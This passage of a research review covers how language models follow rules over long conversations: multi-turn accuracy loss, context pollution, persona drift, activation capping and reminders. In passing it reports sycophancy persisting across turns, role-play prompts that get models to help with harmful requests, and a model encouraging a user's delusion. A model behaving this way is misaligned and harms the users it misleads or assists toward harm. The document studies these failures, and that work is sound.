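Models can also follow rules less reliably when they have a task to do at the same time. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Mittal that combined formatting rules with tasks such as solving arithmetic problems. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%, with the largest drops for rules about the end of an answer and almost none for prohibitions. For one model, a formatting rule also cut accuracy on arithmetic from 93% to 27%. Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to 90% or more.

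### Longer and vaguer instructions

*AGENTIF* (2025) uses instructions from real agent applications, which average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. Some constraints apply only in certain situations, and others concern style or how to use a tool. According to Kutomanov, the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions, and models had the most trouble with complicated structures and tool descriptions. If failures were independent, a model that followed each of 12 constraints about 90% of the time would follow all 12 about 30% of the time.

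A conditional rule can fail in more ways than a simple one. Given "if the user mentions a medical problem, recommend a doctor", a model has to recognise when the condition applies and then carry out the instruction. Counting this rule as one instruction, the same as a requirement to include a certain word, hides this difference. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting work with very long instructions into smaller tasks.

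A rule can be easy to check but hard to follow. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided forbidden keywords in 99.6% of cases, but achieved a specified score on a standard readability formula in only 60.2%. It avoided unsubstantiated superlatives, such as calling a product the best without evidence, in 74.6%. It scored 99.7% on giving the text a clear purpose, which is a much vaguer requirement than a readability score.

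A program can also accept an answer that a person would reject. In Vasileva's tests, 82.4% of the answers that passed a rule requiring code blocks contained empty ones. These answers met the rule as the program defined it but would have given a user no code.

Small changes in wording make compliance even less predictable. Kutomanov describes a study by Dong and colleagues in which a model passed a task only if it succeeded on several close variations of it, such as a paraphrase or a version with distracting text added. Scores were up to 61.8% lower than on the usual test, and 18.3% lower for GPT-5, the most consistent model.

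Most of these tests leave out tone, coherence, factual accuracy and the overall quality of an answer. They also give every rule equal weight, so a missing keyword can count as much as a broken safety rule. Researchers can ask people or models to judge the vaguer qualities, but the measurements become less certain. For FollowBench, a test that includes rules about style and content, Kutomanov reports that experts agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The judge model agreed with the experts in 88% of cases when given one set of directions and 67% when given another. A developer who tells a model to "keep an encouraging tone" may therefore struggle to measure how often it complies.

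## How earlier turns change later answers

The tests of long rule lists give a model all its rules at once. In a chat, people often add requirements over several messages, and the model's answer to each message becomes part of the context.

A model can treat its own earlier guesses like facts the user supplied, because nothing in the way it generates text forces it to treat them differently. Suppose a user asks how long a job will take without giving the number of workers, and the model assumes four. When the user adds that the work is indoors, the context contains both that fact and a calculation based on four workers. An answer that keeps that assumption fits the earlier text, so it may be more probable than one that starts again.

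*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. A user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complicated data, and three messages later asked for another method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from its UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Without its earlier answer in the context, it wrote correct code.

### One request in several pieces

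To measure the effect of revealing a request gradually, Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. One request asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting, one at a time. If a model answers before the message about melting, its answer will probably be three hours instead of the correct five.

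GPT-4o mini simulated the user, choosing which piece of the request to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The models under test were not told that information would arrive gradually. Each conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so a model could have several attempts at a split request but only one at a complete request. The extra attempts favour the split version, which makes a drop in its scores more convincing.

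The study compared the original request, its pieces sent in separate messages, and all the pieces listed in one message. The list was a control, because scores would have fallen there too if splitting and rewording had lost information. Laban and Hayashi ran every request ten times in each condition on 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations. The tasks were solving maths problems and writing code, database queries, commands for other software, table captions and document summaries.

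Every model did worse on every task when the request arrived in pieces over several turns, scoring 39% lower on average than on the original request. When models received the same pieces together as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original score, so information lost in splitting the request explains little of the drop. GPT-4.1 scored 91.7 out of 100 on the original maths problems, 89.7 on the lists and 70.7 on the split versions. On database queries, it fell from 93.0 on the originals to 46.0 on the split versions. Reasoning models did no better than the others. In a smaller test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause a drop.

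Translation was an exception. The same two models translated German documents about as well when the sentences arrived two at a time as when they arrived all at once. A new sentence leaves the translation of the earlier ones mostly unchanged, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. Splitting a task across several messages therefore probably causes a large drop only when the later messages change what the right answer is.

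### Best runs and typical runs

Laban and Hayashi separate a model's best-case ability, which they call aptitude, from its unreliability:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores on one request

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model's average score on ten requests falls from 90% to 60% when each request is split across several turns. The model might now solve six of the requests every time and never solve the other four, which gives an average aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solve the last one. Average aptitude would then still be 90, but unreliability would also be 90.

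The results were closer to the second case. Splitting the requests reduced aptitude by 16% on average and increased unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same split request differed by about 50 points on average.

Four of the six tasks are pass or fail. On these, a model that solves a request in three runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, the same as a model that solves it every time. Aptitude can therefore stay high while a typical run gets much worse. The result shows that models can often still solve a split request, but a user who tries only once gets little benefit from that.

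Lowering the temperature, which makes sampling less random, helped much less when requests were split across turns. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete requests but only from 41.0 to 31.8 on split ones. A small difference in an early answer can change the answers that follow.

Models may do worse partly because they guess early. On code and maths, they scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted a solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is a correlation, and the requests that invite an early guess may also be harder.

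### Tests of newer models

The 15 models are now old. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) confirmed the problem on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Laban and Hayashi had already tested both. The two models kept only about 60% of their list scores.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment on five models, using 627 requests from the same six kinds of task. Only GPT-4o was among the 15 models tested originally. On a scale of 0 to 100, splitting the requests lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest on complete requests but did not have the smallest loss.

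Newer models therefore still have the problem, though it is perhaps less severe in GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The test set-up also affects the size of the loss. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in Laban and Hayashi's test, nine more than in the newer study, so it is safer to compare GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-4o using only the newer study's results. Li and colleagues also limited answers to 1,000 tokens and did not test any Claude or Gemini model.

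### How much history real conversations need

Some messages in an ordinary chat don't matter to later answers, unlike the pieces of a split request. Huang and colleagues had four models answer users' later messages in real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. The models were Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.2. Each model answered with the full history and with four reduced versions, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

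| Version | What the model receives with the current message | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Earlier user messages and a one-sentence summary of each answer | Often better |
| Last exchange | The previous user message and its answer | Often about as good |
| User messages only | Earlier user messages, with a placeholder for each answer | Slightly lower quality, equally on topic |
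| No history | Nothing | Much worse |

The reduced histories that worked well contained roughly an eighth as much text as the full ones. In the main test, the earlier answers came from the original chats. When the earlier answers were each model's own, leaving them out often did not change quality.

Many messages in multi-turn conversations don't depend on earlier turns. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify users' messages in such conversations and found that 36.4% were self-contained. This is a share of messages, not of whole conversations.

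Users' earlier messages are harder to leave out. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, used keyword rules to detect nine kinds of detail in users' messages, such as a budget, a location or a correction. In 50.3% of 670 commercial conversations, and 44.8% of 7,463 from a public research collection, the last message lacked at least one kind of detail that had appeared earlier. A user might set a $900 limit and end by asking "Which is better?" Keyword rules miss many details, and Tannenbaum didn't test whether the missing details would have changed the answers.

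Removing the assistant's earlier answers makes its later ones worse when the user refers back to them. In one WildChat conversation, the user asked for citations, then complained that "the second one is not working". A model can't tell which citation this means without seeing its own list. Removing the model's earlier reasoning can also do harm. A bug in Claude Code deleted it and made the model forgetful.

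Removing earlier answers helps when they contain mistakes or habits that no longer fit. Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for cases where these carry over into later answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, flagged it in 104 of 729 answers from GPT-5.2 (14.3%), and at least once in 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common form, GPT-5.2 continued with an earlier approach after the user had asked for something else.

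To check whether length alone was responsible, the researchers took 96 of the affected answers and replaced every earlier assistant message with unrelated text of the same length. The judge found no pollution in any of the new answers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can't reuse faulty code that is no longer in its context. The researchers also chose only cases where something had gone wrong, and some would probably have gone right on a second attempt with the original history.

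The maths problems from the split-request experiment are a better test because their answers are known. Replacing the model's earlier answers with a placeholder recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the problems this fixed, the model had originally invented a detail and relied on it several turns later, or carried over faulty reasoning that led it to call the problem impossible.

In the filler test, GPT-5.2 once apologised for its earlier replies, saying "they were unrelated garbage text". The researchers had inserted those replies in the assistant's role, and the model responded as if it had written them.

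### Replaying a conversation with one answer changed

Comparing long conversations with short ones can't show that a model's earlier answers cause later mistakes. People with harder tasks tend to have longer conversations, and a user may keep going because the model has already made a mistake. Long conversations also contain more text overall. The split-request experiment avoids the first two problems by using the same requests throughout, but it changes when the model receives the information as well as adding the model's own answers.

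Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the model's earlier answers using finished conversations in which the user's request had been split across several turns. They replaced every earlier assistant message with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write the final answer again. Because the task and the user's words are identical in both versions, a consistent difference in the results must come from the earlier assistant messages.

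Across 2,973 conversations, replacing the content of the earlier answers raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7, a gain of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.1). This recovered about a seventh of the average loss from splitting the requests. Most of the loss remained, perhaps because the model still had to combine requirements from several messages.

The average change was small, but there were large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that required commands for other software. They fell by 13.3 points on code, possibly because the model lost useful drafts. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower overall. Among conversations with a pass or fail result, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures.

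Context length doesn't explain the gain, although "Acknowledged" is much shorter than most answers. In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated the word until it matched the length of each original answer. The gain was 6.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the short version.

They then changed one answer at a time, a method they call Turn Surgery. In a conversation with seven assistant messages, for example, they might replace only the third. The first two stay the same, and the model writes the fourth to seventh again in response to the recorded user messages. The difference in the final score is the effect of the third answer, including any effect it had by changing later ones.

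Li and colleagues applied this to 237 conversations in which splitting the request had lowered the score. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the result, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% made it worse. At least one replacement helped in 63.7% of the conversations. An answer's effect had almost no relation to its distance from the final message, so deleting the oldest answers first would not reliably remove the harmful ones.

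The 63.7% probably includes some recoveries that happened by chance. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and tried about six separate changes to each, and models don't always repeat an answer even at a temperature of 0. When they reran the change with the largest effect twice in each of 60 conversations, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. Replaying the conversations with no changes would show how many recover by chance. The average over all 2,973 conversations is more reliable because it doesn't depend on selecting the failures.

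Replay also leaves out the user's reaction. If the model had asked a question instead of guessing, a real user might have answered it and written different messages afterwards. The results therefore describe how an earlier answer affects later ones when the user's messages stay fixed, and the effect in a live conversation could be larger or smaller.

### Whether one answer predicts the next

A model's manner of answering can persist across turns, as its mistakes can. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (*Old Habits Die Hard*, 2026) gave three open models sequences of related questions and recorded whether each answer showed a certain behaviour, such as sycophancy. They treated each sequence of answers as a Markov chain, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one.

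With sycophancy there are two states: the last answer was sycophantic or it was not. In one set of questions, where the user had suggested the correct answer, the average probabilities were:

| Last answer | Next answer sycophantic | Next answer not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Not sycophantic | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The trace, the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, measures persistence. Here it is 0.55 + 0.77 = 1.32. If the last answer made no difference, the two rows would be identical and the trace would be exactly 1. The excess over 1 is how much a sycophantic answer, compared with a non-sycophantic one, raises the chance that the next answer is sycophantic, 0.55 − 0.23 = 0.32. This influence fades quickly in this chain. Two answers later, the chance of sycophancy is 41% after a sycophantic answer and 30% after a non-sycophantic one.

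The average trace was about 1.58 for refusals and 1.12 for factual errors. For sycophancy, it was 1.14 when the user had suggested a wrong answer. Simhi and colleagues also tested sycophancy in two commercial models. GPT-5 had a trace of 1.23 with correct suggestions and 1.05 with wrong ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 1.40 and 0.99. Sycophancy therefore persisted little or not at all in these models when the user was wrong, which is when it does the most harm.

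A trace above 1 doesn't prove that one answer influenced the next. The researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, so the model might have refused two neighbouring requests even if it had no memory of the first. When they shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared. This could mean that an answer influences later ones only while the questions stay on the same topic, or that grouping similar questions produced much of the pattern.

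A further test on Llama-3.1-8B compared answers to the same question when the preceding answers differed. The reported probabilities sum to traces of 1.17 and 1.05 for the two sets of refusal questions, well below the earlier averages. The traces for sycophancy are 1.20 and 1.13. The comparison is rough because the earlier averages cover three models, but it suggests that similar questions account for much of the persistence in refusals and less of it in sycophancy.

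Simhi and colleagues also examined the open models' activations at the start of each answer. One can picture a layer's activations as an arrow. They averaged the arrows for answers that showed a behaviour, did the same for answers that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for factual errors. Across models and sets of questions, wider angles tended to accompany higher traces (rank correlation 0.78).

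The internal measure may help explain why some behaviours persist more than others. When a model switched from one state to the other, its arrow turned on average only about 77% of the full angle, as if some of the previous state remained. This does not establish the researchers' claim that models are geometrically trapped by their history. Shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence but left the angles about the same, so a wide angle alone can't trap a model. The researchers also did not test whether changing the internal states changed the behaviour.

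### Restarting, consolidating and repairing

The simplest remedy for a conversation that has gone wrong is to start a new one and put everything in the first message. The list condition in Laban and Hayashi's experiment shows that this can work well. On four of the six tasks, they also tested two remedies that keep the conversation going.

| How the request arrives | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
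| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces as a list in a new conversation | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, repeating all earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| In pieces, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

*Found in Conversation* (2026), which proposes a training method for the same problem, measures a remedy by the share of lost performance it recovers, counting the list score as full recovery. Repeating the earlier pieces each time recovers about 34% for GPT-4o mini and 20% for GPT-4o. Repeating everything at the end recovers 47% and 55%, but in a real conversation nobody knows which message will be the last.

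The final message in the last row contains the same information as the list, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than it did with the list, and GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower, even though both also had chances to succeed earlier in the conversation. The earlier turns evidently lowered the scores, which is a good reason to start a new conversation.

Laban and Hayashi recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then starting a new conversation with the result. However, their lists came from the original requests rather than from a model's summary. If the model has already misunderstood the user, its summary may include the misunderstanding, so it is worth checking before reuse. Memories that a product saves from a conversation could preserve an error in the same way.

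Restarting is a poor choice if the user's information disappears too. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, tested a more selective method called Loci. It records how the assistant interpreted each exchange and, when the user rejects a proposal, estimates which interpretation was wrong. Suppose an assistant booking a flight has recorded "before 6 p.m.", "direct" and "under $300", and the user rejects its suggestion. Loci considers each flight the user might really want:

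| Possible flight | Probability | Interpretations that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | Time |
| B | 0.3 | Price |
| C | 0.1 | Time and price |

Each interpretation's score is the total probability of the flights it rules out. In this invented example, the time scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, the price scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and "direct" scores 0. The scores can add up to more than 1 because several interpretations may be wrong at once. Loci deletes an interpretation with a very high score, asks the user about one with a moderate score, and otherwise continues.

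Morosini and colleagues measured how many extra exchanges, on average, an assistant needed to reach the right answer after an error. They used a guessing game like Twenty Questions, first with planted errors and then with errors a model made on its own. They also used service dialogues, such as finding a hotel, with planted errors.

| Method | Game, planted errors | Game, natural errors | Service dialogues |
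|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from nothing | 63.8 | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Check the latest interpretation first | 13.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Loci | 10.0 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

Restarting here discarded everything except the fact that the last guess was wrong. It did so badly in the game because the assistant had to ask its questions again. In the service dialogues, the user had only a few requirements to repeat, and restarting was the best alternative to Loci. These results don't contradict the advice to consolidate, because consolidating keeps all the user's information.

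Llama 3.1 8B was not good at finding its own mistakes. In the game with natural errors, it ranked its earlier interpretations by how likely they were to need repair. Using Loci's ranking instead cut the average effort needed to recover by 41%. Loci gave similar results with Qwen3-8B in the same game, but the study did not test larger models.

Loci's gains are measured in exchanges saved, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracy figures for the other remedies. Loci also needs a complete list of what the user might want, a goal that doesn't change, and a clear rejection when the assistant gets it wrong. A flight search can meet those conditions, but a request for advice on a business plan usually can't. For such requests, the evidence better supports starting a new conversation with a checked summary of the user's requirements.

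## Drift from the assigned character in long sessions

A long conversation can weaken the character that a system prompt assigns, even if the answers contain no mistakes. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two chatbots their own system prompts and had them talk to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both now long out of date, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

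The study proposed attention decay as a cause of drift. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens in the context, so the system prompt's share tends to shrink as more text follows it. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 200-token prompt would get 20% in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2% in one of 10,000. In practice, the measured share stayed almost constant within each turn and dropped from one turn to the next. The researchers tested a remedy called split-softmax, which guarantees the system prompt a minimum share of attention. It compared favourably with two strong alternatives, which is some evidence that attention decay contributes to drift.

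A model without a system prompt still has a character, the helpful assistant that post-training produced. It can drift from that character too.

### Measuring distance from the trained assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, they computed a direction as follows:

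1. They took 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, with five system prompts for each. The model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. A judge model removed answers that did not play the role.
3. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers.
4. They computed the same average for the model's ordinary behaviour, using neutral prompts such as "Respond as yourself" or no system prompt.
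5. They subtracted the average of the role results from the ordinary one.

The result is the Assistant Axis. An answer's projection onto the axis is a weighted sum of its activations, as in a linear probe, with the axis's components as the weights. Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, averaging (5, 4) for the assistant and (2, 0) for the other roles. The difference is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The assistant then projects to 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 and the other roles to 1.2. An answer with activations (3, 2) projects to 3.4, which is slightly closer to the other roles than to the assistant.

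Changing a model's position on the axis also changed its behaviour. In one example, the system prompt told Qwen to be an economist. With its activations unchanged, Qwen answered a question about its origins by saying it was a language model from Alibaba. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

### Why some conversations move further than others

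Lu and colleagues then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three target models had no system prompt, so they had no assigned character to forget. All three stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

The kind of message seems to explain much of the difference. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and demands that a model describe its own experience moved them away from it. A person writing code sends one practical request after another, and each probably brings the model back to its usual role.

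A statistical analysis supports this explanation. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. The model's position therefore depended more on the current request than on gradual drift, although the user's messages were partly reactions to the model. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing an information broker who helps with insider trading. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it had returned to the assistant range, and it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

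A model can move far from the assistant character without behaving badly. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved Qwen about equally far, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across many roles, distance from the assistant character correlated moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52), and answers given close to that character were very rarely harmful.

People checked the simulated conversations for naturalness, and the pattern was the same whichever of three models played the user. Real users might still behave differently. The target models were also much less capable than the best commercial models and did not use extended reasoning.

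### Limiting the movement

To keep a model near its usual character, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the projection and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and an answer's projection is 3, the formula adds 2v to raise the projection to 5. A projection of 8 would stay the same. The researchers set τ near the assistant's average position and had to apply the cap at several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

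Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that tell a model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Without capping, those prompts worked at least 65% of the time, so about a quarter or more would still succeed. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. The researchers chose the capping settings after trying many, so the balance between safety and ability might be slightly worse on new tests.

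They also replayed conversations that had gone badly, keeping the user's messages unchanged. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's belief that the two of them were discovering a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. With capping, Qwen hedged its claims and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. These individual examples don't establish how often capping would help vulnerable users.

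### Coding sessions with thousands of steps

A fifteen-turn session is short for a coding agent. For *CONTEXTECHO* (2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues collected 57 real sessions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, most of them software work. They used one session, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, to compare 23 models from 10 organizations.

At 12 points in that session, the researchers copied the context and added an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer that begins by denying any personal preferences might score 3, while one that simply picks Python scores 0. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

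| Model | Score after filler | Score after the session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. Neither the company that made a model nor its use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap. In a later extension to newer models, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

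Opus 4.1's result is not good evidence of stability, because the model already stated preferences freely after filler and its score had little room to fall. In another test, which asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, its answers were typically almost eight times as long after the session as after filler.

All 23 models received the same transcript of a Claude agent at work, and none was tested on a long session of its own. For models from other companies, the experiment measures whether they pick up another model's manner.

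The measured size of the effect also depends on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of 0.17 according to the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed more closely on which models drifted more.

The change usually came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step, and Sonnet 4.6 had the same gap by step 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap shrank slightly over time.

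Summarizing the session did not reliably restore the original manner. Ding and colleagues compared answers before and after 169 points where the harness replaced earlier text with a summary, and the average gap changed by only −0.03. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had about the same effect as the real history. A summary of coding work may therefore contain enough relevant material to sustain the effect.

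### When the persona leaves the system prompt

A harness can also stop supplying a persona altogether. In February 2026 this happened to "Paul", a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Paul received scheduled messages, called heartbeats, that told it to check whether anything needed doing. After several heartbeats, it referred to Paul as someone else when it replied to its user's greeting.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces a persona failure to a harness that supplied the persona text only when a session started. When the session resumed, the context still contained the conversation history but not the persona text. Fraile Navarro first suspected that repeated heartbeats had worn the persona away, but the failure never occurred in 46 attempts with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, including an exact replay of the incident.

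Fraile Navarro then deliberately reproduced the fault. When the system prompt lacked the persona, 37 of 40 sessions failed after 1 to 15 heartbeats. The agent spoke of Paul as another person, denied being in contact with the user or replied with the code meant for heartbeats. None of the 20 sessions that kept the persona failed. One heartbeat was enough to cause a failure, and more heartbeats did not make failure more likely.

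The conversation history alone could sometimes maintain the persona. When the last exchange before the system text disappeared was a conversation with a person and contained many details about Paul, the model did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. Restoring the system text prevented the failure in all 10 sessions where it returned in time for the user's message, and brought Paul back in five other sessions where he had already disappeared.

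A user could easily miss the change. When the greeting did not include Paul's name, all 10 agents without the persona text replied normally, but each identified itself as Claude when asked who was speaking. Another test used 18 agents that had failed and then seemed to recover after the user corrected them. Only 1 still spoke as Paul when asked, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the system text.

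In this harness, the system prompt kept the persona stable through exchanges that didn't mention it. Fraile Navarro removed the persona text rather than moving it into the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that the same words work better in a system prompt than elsewhere. About 27,000 characters of the harness's own system prompt remained and may have encouraged the agent to identify as Claude. The results cover one model and one kind of fault, which the makers of the agent software have since fixed.

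### Timing and content of reminders

Ding and colleagues tried to reverse the change in coding sessions with a reminder of about 78 tokens. The reminder described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then gave an example of a short answer to a formatting request. On Claude Sonnet 5, the reminder raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3, and the score was still high about 100 messages later. Restating the session's original goal had a weaker effect that faded.

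The near-perfect score is partly a result of the test's design. The reminder states that the model has no preferences, and the questions are about its preferences, so some of the improvement comes from the model following a new instruction. Unrelated exchanges with the same structure, such as one about converting units, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16. Apparently, any short, orderly exchange partly returns the model to its usual manner.

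Putting the reminder in a recent user message worked slightly better than putting the same content in the system prompt on all four Claude models tested. Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.00 with the reminder in the user message and 2.57 with it in the system prompt. A system prompt is a reliable place to keep a persona, but recent text can influence the next answer more.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared reminders for an assigned persona. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about school. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3. Without reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54.

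| Reminder | Timing | Final score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.6 | None |
| Two sentences referring to the system prompt | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences referring to the system prompt | After detected drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona text | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona text | After detected drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction about particular behaviours | After detected drift | 18.9 | 87% |

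Waiting for drift before sending a reminder was not reliably better overall than sending reminders on a fixed schedule. By the time the harness detected drift, the persona had already weakened. The detection threshold was also so sensitive that the harness usually sent four or five general reminders, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

Content mattered more. Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than pointing back to it, and specific instructions worked best. A monitor model wrote these instructions by comparing recent ratings with the student's early behaviour, to correct symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. But the same judges scored the outcome on the same 18 symptoms, so the corrections targeted exactly what the test measured. The 87% figure may therefore overstate how much more convincing the whole character became.

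Each of these reminders stayed in the context for only one reply, while the reminder in the coding experiment remained in the history. This may be why one reminder was enough in the coding experiment, while the student persona kept fading between reminders.

### Conversations between models

When two models talk without a person, nobody brings the conversation back to a practical task. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic. Pairs of copies of the same model started near the other pairs but moved towards a region typical of that model. This also happened when the models had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

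One of Ko and Geiping's statistics is weaker evidence than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the first model's own replies. They treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, and every model scored above 1. But two models whose replies were scattered identically around the same point would score about 2, and half the models scored less than that.

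In mixed pairs, one model often influenced the other more. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew its partners towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

Ko and Geiping also describe a pattern Anthropic reported in 2025. When copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other, over 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to short symbolic messages, a state Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". The cause is uncertain, but one proposed explanation is that each copy responds with a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, replies would be 6.7 times as effusive after twenty increases.

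### Declining attention or a return to defaults

An assigned character may weaken because the model's attention to the persona text decays, and the model's trained defaults may then replace it. The results for the student persona are consistent with both explanations, since its symptoms faded over time and putting the persona text back into the recent context slowed the decline.

Loss of attention to the system prompt does not explain other results as easily. The models in the Assistant Axis conversations had no system prompt, yet they moved away from their trained default. In the coding sessions, real transcripts changed the answers more than filler of the same length did, so length alone cannot explain the difference. Length may still matter, because much of the change seems to occur even when the added text is meaningless. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.68 points lower after a real session than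 with no earlier text, but only 0.20 points lower than it did after filler.

Comparing prohibitions with rules that require an action also helps to separate the explanations for drift. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* tested 12 models at different depths of conversation. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with rules that required an action stayed at 100%. Declining attention to the instructions should weaken both. The study attributes the difference to the conversation history, where a required action leaves examples for the model to repeat but an obeyed prohibition leaves no trace. Vasileva's finding that models are good at avoiding forbidden words came from single answers, so it may not hold over a long conversation.

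The conversation history played a similar role in Paul's case. When earlier messages were in Paul's voice, the agent could keep speaking as Paul with no persona text in the system prompt, but it usually stopped after one impersonal heartbeat. This is good evidence that the agent falls back on a default when nothing recent supports the persona, although the remaining system text may have contributed.

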